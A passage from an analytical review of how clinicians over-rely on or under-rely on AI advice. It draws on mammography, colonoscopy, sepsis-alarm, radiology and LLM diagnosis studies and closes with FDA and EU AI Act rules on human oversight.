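In ordinary practice, researchers rarely know which advice was wrong, so they cannot easily calculate how often clinicians followed it. They can at least look for the harm that widespread over-reliance should cause.

MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard double reading. If radiologists were missing many more cancers because the AI had not marked them, more women should have developed interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, with a confidence interval ranging from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

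This result is compatible with the eye-tracking study. Suppose a system marks 85 of 100 cancers and misses 15. If radiologists' sensitivity on the missed cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in that study, they miss about five that they would have found without the system. They still find more cancers overall if the marks help them find at least six more of the other 85. MASAI therefore makes it unlikely that over-reliance outweighed the benefits of the system it tested, but radiologists may still have missed some cancers that they would have noticed without it.

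*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some consultations had the help of a chatbot called PreA. To look for over-reliance, the researchers tested whether a classification program could distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with and without PreA, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, and concluded that doctors had not copied the chatbot's assessments.

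That is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it does not show how often doctors relied on the chatbot too much, because the analysis did not look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong. A few bad suggestions that doctors accepted could go unnoticed among many ordinary notes. The notes might also look the same with and without the chatbot because doctors ignored it when it was right.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

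A clinician can catch a system's errors only if she could have done the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues investigated whether regular use of AI weakens that ability. They studied doctors working without AI advice, so the study does not measure over-reliance, but doctors who lose skill would be less able to recognise bad advice later.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks polyps on the screen during colonoscopy. Afterwards the system turned on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

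The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, this adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times as high as before.

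Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks might keep searching less widely when the AI is not in use.

The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies before introducing AI and 1,382 afterwards, including those that used AI. The number rose because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors more tired or with less time. Zhou (2025), in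 *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search the bowel. She also thinks differences between the patients before and after probably remain despite the adjustment.

Detection rates fell most where they had been highest. At one centre the rate fell by 12.1 points from 39.7%. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed.

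The detection rate in procedures with AI was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but no higher than the 28.4% before the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it has already made worse. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

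The 25.3% detection rate with AI is also a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. In 20 earlier trials, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in Poland had only become worse at searching alone, one might expect their results with AI to be at least as good as their results before it was introduced. Their searching may have deteriorated too much for the AI to make up for it, but a busier clinic or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall, because either would lower detection both with and without AI.

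Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A changed habit may be quicker to reverse than a lost skill. A study could test this by removing the system for several months and seeing whether detection recovers.

A longer study from Japan found no such decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises results from 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In procedures without AI, doctors whose detection rate had started at 25% or more kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study compared matched patients but did not assign them at random, so it shares some of the Polish study's weaknesses. However, its three years gave any loss of skill much longer to appear.

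A letter about the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found adenomas of 6 mm or more, high-grade abnormalities and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software's marks may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a serious form of over-reliance, because doctors could miss a dangerous growth even if every mark were correct. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a difference this large may be due more to which patients had AI than to where their doctors were looking.

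## When do clinicians reject advice that is right?

An alarm can be worth having even if most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a dangerous condition, and an alarm for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and the alarm sounds for 16 of them. It also sounds for 98 of the 980 patients who don't have it, so only 16 of its 114 alerts, or about 14%, are right.

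Staff learn from experience how often an alarm is wrong, and a run of bad luck can make it seem worse than it is. When 86% of alerts are false, about one nurse in four will find that her first nine are all false. If she decides the alarm is useless and stops responding, she will no longer see most of the cases it gets right, so her opinion is unlikely to recover. People who receive many alerts also tend to respond to fewer of them, including the correct ones, which is known as alert fatigue. Something similar may explain why second readers in Sossavi and colleagues' mammography study dismissed some cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

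### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

A nurse who ignores an alert that turns out to be right has under-relied on the alarm, but she may not have under-trusted it. In the example, an alert raises the chance that a patient has the condition from 2% to 14%, and silence lowers it to about 0.5%. If she believes this but skips an alert because another patient is bleeding, she has judged the alarm correctly. She under-trusts it if she thinks a flagged patient is no more likely to be ill than anyone else.

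Whether she should respond also depends on what the response involves. If it is a bedside visit, staff find one case for about every seven visits. At five minutes a visit, that is 36 minutes per case, which is worthwhile if the condition can kill within hours but not if tomorrow's routine blood test would reveal it anyway. If the response is a powerful drug, 98 patients would receive it needlessly, and a doctor would be right to want more evidence first.

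Whether an alarm is worth answering also depends on what staff already know. Suppose they have recognised 12 of the 16 cases before the alarm sounds. They then find only four new cases in 114 visits, or one for every two hours or more of work. The alarm is as accurate as before, but staff have a much better reason to ignore it.

### Two sepsis alarms

Sepsis alarms work in roughly these conditions, and two American ones have drawn very different responses. Epic Systems, which makes electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Both scan patients' records and warn staff that someone may have sepsis, whereas the AI Clinician recommends doses for patients who already have it.

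A common measure of such a model's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation of the Epic model, meaning that outsiders tested it on patients whose data the developers had not used. Sánchez reports an AUC of 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only a little over 2% of its alerts came within 24 hours of the start of sepsis, so staff would have had to answer more than 40 alerts to find one patient in that window. Results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs in external validations from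 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The alerts also tended to come late. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUCs, in which case the last is close to chance. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor who ordered antibiotics because she suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score and then receive a correct alert for the sepsis she already suspected.

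The commentary adds that in 2023 staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts. It attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failings. If the model performed as it did in the 2021 validation, most of the ignored alerts were false, and much of the low response may have been justified distrust rather than the under-trust that such a rate would normally suggest.

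Clinicians responded to TREWS far more often. Between April 2018 and March 2020, it screened 469,419 hospital visits at five Johns Hopkins hospitals and flagged 6.7% of them. It flagged 82% of the patients whom researchers later classified as having had sepsis. About a quarter of the patients it flagged were in that group. Clinicians were supposed to open each alert and record whether they thought the patient had sepsis. They did so for 89% of flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours.

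Clinicians rejected some correct alerts even after evaluating the patient. Among the flagged patients with sepsis whom they evaluated, they agreed that sepsis was present in 71% and rejected the alert in 29%, or about 2,200 patients. The published counts imply that they also accepted about a quarter of the false alerts. About 27% of the alerts they evaluated were right, compared with 51% of those they accepted, so their judgement screened out many false alerts but also missed many cases of sepsis. Some of those rejections may have been correct at the time, because clinicians had to say whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and the alarm was meant to sound early.

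Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient was younger, lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways. This is understandable, but an alert is most useful when a doctor would not recognise the sepsis unaided. Dismissals were also more common in the evening and at night. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate a new alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours, as alert fatigue would predict. They were more likely to evaluate it promptly if they worked in the emergency department or had recently dealt with another alert.

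Patients with sepsis received their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed or did not evaluate it. The commentary also credits TREWS with reducing deaths from sepsis. But the deployment studies did not assign patients at random. Clinicians probably confirm an alert fastest when sepsis is obvious, and they would have treated many of those patients quickly without the alert.

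The commentary attributes TREWS's better results partly to its developers having designed it with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start, but it acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. The difference in accuracy seems at least as good an explanation. TREWS may also have benefited from comparison with its predecessor. At the hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a short list of criteria for inflammation and organ failure.

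### The second Epic model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its model that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the sites, they set each one's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

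| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was more accurate than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version also held up better when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on suspected sepsis, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90.

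A nurse's experience of the new version would still depend heavily on where she worked. Per 1,000 visits, it would flag about 188 patients at Michigan, 163 of them wrongly, and about 50 at MetroHealth, 39 of them wrongly. A nurse who moved from Michigan to MetroHealth and kept her opinion of the alarm would trust it too little, even though the product and version were the same.

Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but those that remained were no more likely to be right. The model also cannot produce a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this limitation excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis, so the model's real sensitivity there would be lower than 60%.

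The study measured the model's accuracy, not whether staff had become more willing to respond. Some staff are unlikely to have seen any improvement, because Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still had the original version, while 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. Wong and colleagues note that the new Epic model's AUCs are generally lower than those reported for TREWS and two other advanced sepsis models, though higher than those of more commonly used scores.

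### Radiologists who moved only part of the way

Doctors also make poor use of advice that is better than their own judgement, so false alarms cannot be the whole explanation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each image by itself, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The paper's latest version is from August 2026, but the AI model is from 2019, so the experiment is better evidence about how radiologists reason than about what current software can do.

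The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the participating radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the participants' own would have reached 0.88. With the AI's help, the average gap between the participants' estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average the participants became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

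Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI improved radiologists' performance when it was confident that a disease was absent and worsened it when its own estimate was uncertain. It helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that the patient didn't have the disease. About 48% of the radiologists improved.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence. It uses the odds of disease and a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. In simplified form, the model is:

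new odds = (radiologist's own odds)^d × (AI's likelihood ratio)^b

If both exponents are 1, the radiologist gives both pieces of evidence full weight. In the version that fitted the data best, the exponent was 0.88 for the radiologists' own view (d) and 0.26 for the AI's (b), so they gave their own view much more weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect".

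Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia (odds of 0.25). The AI then gives a result that is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At full weight, her odds would rise to 2.5 (a probability of 71%). With the estimated weights, they rise only to about 0.54 (35%).

However, 71% is right only if the AI's evidence is independent of hers, and it may not be, because both have looked at the same X-ray. If the AI is responding to a faint shadow that she has already taken into account, its result adds nothing, and she should stay at 20%. The best-fitting model implies that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent even when it overlaps with their own. Her answer of 35% is therefore too low if the AI has noticed something new and too high if it has only detected the same shadow.

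The second mistake is needed to explain why the AI sometimes made decisions worse. A radiologist who only gave good evidence too little weight would still adjust her estimate in the right direction, though by too little, so her decisions could not get worse. One who ignores the overlap may adjust it in the wrong direction. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own, although someone combining the evidence correctly would have lowered it. When a disease is present in fewer than 30% of cases, an AI estimate of 30% seems like a warning, but it should mildly reassure a radiologist who has already seen something suspicious in the image.

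Agarwal and colleagues did not specify this model before collecting the data, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. A misunderstanding would be under-trust in the ordinary sense, and better information about the AI's accuracy might correct it. But a radiologist who reasons badly could know the AI's accuracy exactly and still combine its advice wrongly with her own view. The researchers think most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its output, unless radiologists can overcome these errors.

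An experiment gives radiologists little time to get used to an AI tool, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

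This may be under-trust that faded with experience, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured agreement, which does not show who was right. The number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled over the period, so some may have accepted more flags because they had less time to question them. Patient mortality did not change, but a modest number of wrong decisions would barely affect it. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software flagged, while others accepted almost all of them, and it is hard to see how both could have been responding correctly to the same software.

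### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

With LLMs, the gap between what the AI could do and what doctors gained from it was at first even wider. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-4 scored 92% alone but barely improved the scores of the doctors who used it. One explanation was that the doctors lacked skill and experience in questioning an LLM. They might have rejected its good advice or never obtained it.

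Because of that result, Everett and colleagues built the version of GPT-4 that they tested in *From Tool to Teammate*. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) went further by removing the need to ask the AI anything. The trial gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Those in the AI group made their own diagnosis, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and could change their answer.

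| Trial | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

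The last column shows how much of the difference between unaided doctors and the AI disappeared when doctors used it. The scores aren't comparable across trials because the first two graded doctors' reasoning, while Bentegeac and colleagues counted how often the correct diagnosis was among a participant's top three. Their control group also had no reference sources to consult, which made it easier for the AI to help.

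Doctors in the later trials used the AI much better than those in Goh's trial, but they still missed a third to a half of the possible gain. Bentegeac and colleagues identified some of what was missed. In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and kept the other 93, an under-reliance rate of 52%. The correct diagnosis was on the screen, so difficulty in questioning the AI cannot be the reason.

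Bentegeac and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors described filtering an AI's output through their own reasoning, which fits the pattern of giving one's own view extra weight. Most people would want a doctor to do this, and it can protect against bad advice. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include answers GPT-5 agreed with, so the chance of being misled when it was wrong was probably higher than one in 69. Even so, participants lost much of the possible gain by filtering. The AI group's score rose from 25.4% to 57.5%, but would have reached about 77% if participants had adopted every suggestion.

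The doctors could not have known this in advance. The written cases were also tidier than real ones, because each gave selected information about a single diagnosis. A doctor who copied GPT-5 on a ward might have done much worse.

Other recent studies have found both large and small gains. Bentegeac and colleagues describe another trial by Qazi's group in which doctors in a lower-middle-income country took a course on using AI, then scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The study had no comparison group, so part of the increase may have come from seeing the same cases a second time.

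By contrast, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who received an LLM's radiology advice as a plain answer were only five percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8). The format of the advice had a large effect. Doctors may therefore not follow correct advice even when it comes from a newer model, and the format of the advice may matter as much as its accuracy.

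### Blame, jobs and reputation

A doctor can believe that a system is right and still have reasons to overrule it. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* describes an argument by Price and colleagues (2019) about American malpractice law, which protects doctors who follow the standard of care but not those who depart from it. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose of a drug, and the doctor thinks it is 90% likely to be the better choice. If the patient comes to harm, she may be liable if she followed the advice, but the law protects her if she gave the usual dose. Her safest course legally is to reject advice that she thinks is probably right, and to use the AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway.

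The incentive reverses if following the AI becomes the standard of care. Even a doctor who is 90% sure the AI is wrong would then be legally safer following it, because a court could hold her responsible for a bad outcome if she ignored it. The same kind of law could therefore encourage under-reliance now and over-reliance later. Doctors are also unsure whether they, the developer or the hospital would be at fault if they followed bad advice.

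Experiments with lay people suggest that doctors may already be under pressure to follow a computer's advice. In the studies by Pezzo and Pezzo and by Nurek and Kostopoulou, people judged a doctor less harshly after a bad outcome if she had followed the computer. Participants in these studies did not give legal verdicts, but if jurors think the same way, a doctor who overrules advice to investigate further takes a greater risk than one who follows it. The fear that Price and colleagues describe would then apply mainly to unusual treatments, where following the AI means doing something that other doctors would not.

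Concern for reputation could also lead a doctor to either reject or accept the software's advice. In a study by Reis and colleagues, members of the public rated doctors as less competent if their advertisements mentioned AI. A doctor who expects her colleagues to feel the same has a reason to stick to her own diagnosis, even when the software's is better. But in a department where everyone uses the software, she may be more embarrassed to have overruled it and been wrong.

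Doctors may also resist a system because of what it could do to their jobs. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* cites a 2023 international survey in which 38% of radiologists feared that AI would replace them, though those who knew more about AI tended to be less afraid. It adds that doctors may suspect a hospital of choosing software to save money rather than for its clinical accuracy, especially if they weren't consulted about the purchase. Even when that suspicion is correct, it may lead a doctor to reject good advice, because software bought to save money can still be right about a patient.

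## What brings clinicians' trust closer to a system's real competence?

Warning doctors about an AI system's mistakes may lead them to reject more of its correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice. If so, the warning has lowered their trust without helping them tell good advice from bad. A useful remedy reduces over-reliance without raising under-reliance, but few trials have measured both.

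### A traffic light for each case

In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a change in how information appears that leaves people free to decide. Seventy-two doctors, all trained in using LLMs, judged six written cases. They could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, but the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw the recommendations alone, and the other also saw the nudge.

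The nudge showed doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel, and a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light with each recommendation. According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

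Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may recover roughly half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different doctors.

The abstract gives one score for all six cases, so it does not show whether doctors became less willing to accept the three correct recommendations. If the nudge raised scores by 20 points in the three flawed cases but lowered them by 4.8 points in the three correct ones, because doctors had grown wary of good advice, the average gain would still be 7.6 points, as in the trial. If the system were wrong in only one case in ten, the same two effects would lower scores by an average of 2.3 points. The registration includes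 a plan to compare the nudge's effect across the different colours, which should help to settle this.

Qazi and colleagues gave both parts of the nudge together, so the trial cannot show which part worked. The traffic light seems the more likely cause because it can differ between good and bad recommendations. ChatGPT's usual accuracy is the same figure in every case, so it cannot help a doctor pick out the wrong answers. A trial with four groups (neither part, each part alone, and both) would separate the effects.

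The colours could also mislead a doctor who took red to mean "wrong". If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the average confidence in a recommendation were 85%, the light would be red, but the recommendation would still be right 85% of the time if the confidence ratings were accurate.

Planted errors may also be easier for the three LLMs to detect than real ones. A person wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so another LLM that worked through the case would probably disagree with them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, may make it too, and the other two may have learned it from similar texts. The light could then be green for a wrong answer, and a doctor might check that answer less carefully than they would without the light.

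### Committing to an answer first

A common proposal is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI and software security, cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The clinical evidence is less favourable. The veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed less often with the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, and the trial of GPT-4 found no significant difference in overall scores between deciding first and seeing the advice first.

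In a more recent experiment, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) tested CORA, an LLM-based system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether any of the cited sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

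Physicians who had been wrong switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when CORA was right, and physicians who had been right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. Both figures depended heavily on what the physicians thought of the sources.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
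| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking the sources was somewhat useful. In these disagreements, CORA was right in 84% of the cases where a source seemed to support it and in 67% of the others. But the physicians responded to apparent support more strongly than this difference justified. They gave up 15 of 23 correct answers of their own when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one, and rejected 33 of 50 correct answers from CORA when no source seemed to support them.

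The experiment does not show that the citations caused this, because nobody saw CORA's answers without them. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources, even though they were told to judge the two separately. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the effect of writing down an answer beforehand is also unknown. Still, in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong, these physicians abandoned a correct answer they had already written down.

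### Advice only on request

A hospital could show a system's advice only when a clinician asks for it. No trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to optional or automatic advice and compared how they handled it. In the earlier trial from Pakistan, doctors in both groups could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and the planted errors still lowered doctors' scores. Because neither group received advice automatically, the trial doesn't show whether automatic advice would have done more harm.

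An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives some indirect support for having doctors ask for AI advice only when they are unsure. AI predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure but made confident ones perform worse, so asking only when unsure might keep most of the benefit and avoid some of the harm. This would not help a doctor who is confident but wrong, because she would not ask. It also cannot work for alarms, which are meant to alert a nurse who has not thought of asking.

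### Training and practice

All the doctors in the nudge trial had completed at least 10 hours of instruction, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating an LLM's output. The nudge still raised their scores, so their training had left room for improvement. But because both groups had been trained, this trial, like the earlier one, cannot show what the training achieved. No trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to training or no training and then counted how much right and wrong advice they rejected.

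The course's content may matter more than its length. A general lesson that LLMs make mistakes gives doctors a reason to doubt every answer equally. Sossavi and colleagues instead gave their second readers a summary of one system's common failures. The summary may have helped, but its effect is unknown because every reader had it.

Practice cases with feedback would teach a clinician about a particular system more directly. In the closest clinical study, though, by Vinas and colleagues, physicians still believed the AI's false labels after seeing 60 outcomes. Feedback on old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, such as mammograms followed by a biopsy, would be clearer than learning whether one patient recovered, but no one has yet tested it well with clinicians.

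The cases in such a practice set would need to be chosen carefully. A system that is right 90% of the time makes an average of two errors in 20 cases, but about one random set in eight would contain none. A radiologist who practised on a set without errors would learn to trust the system without seeing it fail. The hospital could deliberately add errors, but it would have to tell her, or she might come to expect far more errors than the system usually makes. She should also practise on correct answers that look doubtful, since rejecting those is the mistake a course on AI errors is most likely to encourage.

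### Measuring the system where it works

Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that clinicians form their trust over a system's whole life in a hospital, from the choice of training data to monitoring after launch, and that researchers have focused too much on explanations. One of their examples is Sepsis Watch, an alarm whose developers met monthly with leaders of the emergency department. The developers also trained the nurses during the first two weeks of the pilot and, after a month, took feedback to the committee in charge, which changed several procedures.

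These steps could bring trust closer to competence, but Browne and colleagues do not report whether they did. Much of their advice is about raising trust, such as the recommendation to have a "clinical champion", a respected insider who promotes the system to colleagues. A persuasive champion would raise staff's trust whether the alarm was good or bad. Their evidence about what clinicians want to know is more helpful. Some pathologists asked how many cases, and what types, the developers had trained a system on. They saw this as similar to asking where a colleague had trained.

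Local monitoring would show how well the system performs on the hospital's own patients, which training data cannot show. With the updated Epic sepsis model, for example, flagged patients were twice as likely to have sepsis at one site as at another. But no trial seems to have tested whether publishing local results makes staff accept more of the right alerts or fewer of the wrong ones. The nudge trial came closest by showing doctors an accuracy figure, but that figure came from standard datasets, and the doctors saw it together with the traffic light.

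Small departments would also struggle to produce reliable figures. If 170 of 200 flagged patients have the disease, the department can estimate that 85% of flags are correct, give or take about five points. With 20 flagged patients a month, the margin for one month is about 16 points, so a large decline could look like bad luck. The staff would need ten months to reach 200 flagged patients, and the maker might have changed the software by then. Hospitals with the same version and similar patients could pool their results. They would also have to follow up some of the patients the system had cleared, to estimate how many cases it missed.

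### The FDA's rule on reviewing the reasons

Regulators influence trust partly by deciding what role a system may have. In the United States, the role also affects whether the FDA regulates the software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets a 2016 law that exempts some software for health professionals from device regulation. The FDA published this guidance, which is not legally binding, on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January.

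To be exempt, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

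Image readers fail the first condition and remain devices. A sepsis alarm would presumably fail the last, because the FDA doesn't think clinicians have time to review the reasons for advice on an urgent, critical decision. The agency cites automation bias, which it says includes both following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. It says urgency makes this bias worse.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley on the 6 January version, notes that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. There is now much better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice, but not that urgency makes them do so more often.

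The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version in one way that affects reliance. According to Cooley, the FDA previously expected exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. It now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option was appropriate. The software may have to make that judgement itself, and if it is wrong, the doctor will not see the alternative she needed.

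Under the guidance, developers should provide information that could help a doctor judge the software's competence. This includes the intended patients, the data behind the software, validation results and any groups for whom its performance is untested. The output should also mention missing or unexpected data about the individual patient. A doctor who learns that the software had no recent kidney test for a patient has a reason to doubt that particular answer, which is more useful than a general warning.

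The FDA's guidance is weak where it assumes that a doctor who can review the reasons for advice will not rely on it too much. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could review CORA's sources, and they were answering written questions with no patient waiting. They still abandoned most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Heatmaps did not protect clinicians from biased models either. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests, but these would have to include wrong advice and show that doctors reject it. The guidance also does not address doctors who reject good advice.

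Under the exemption, software that meets the four conditions can reach a hospital without FDA clearance. A doctor who assumes that the FDA has checked everything on her screen will therefore be wrong about this software, which depends most on her own checking.

### Article 14 and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as "high-risk". *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

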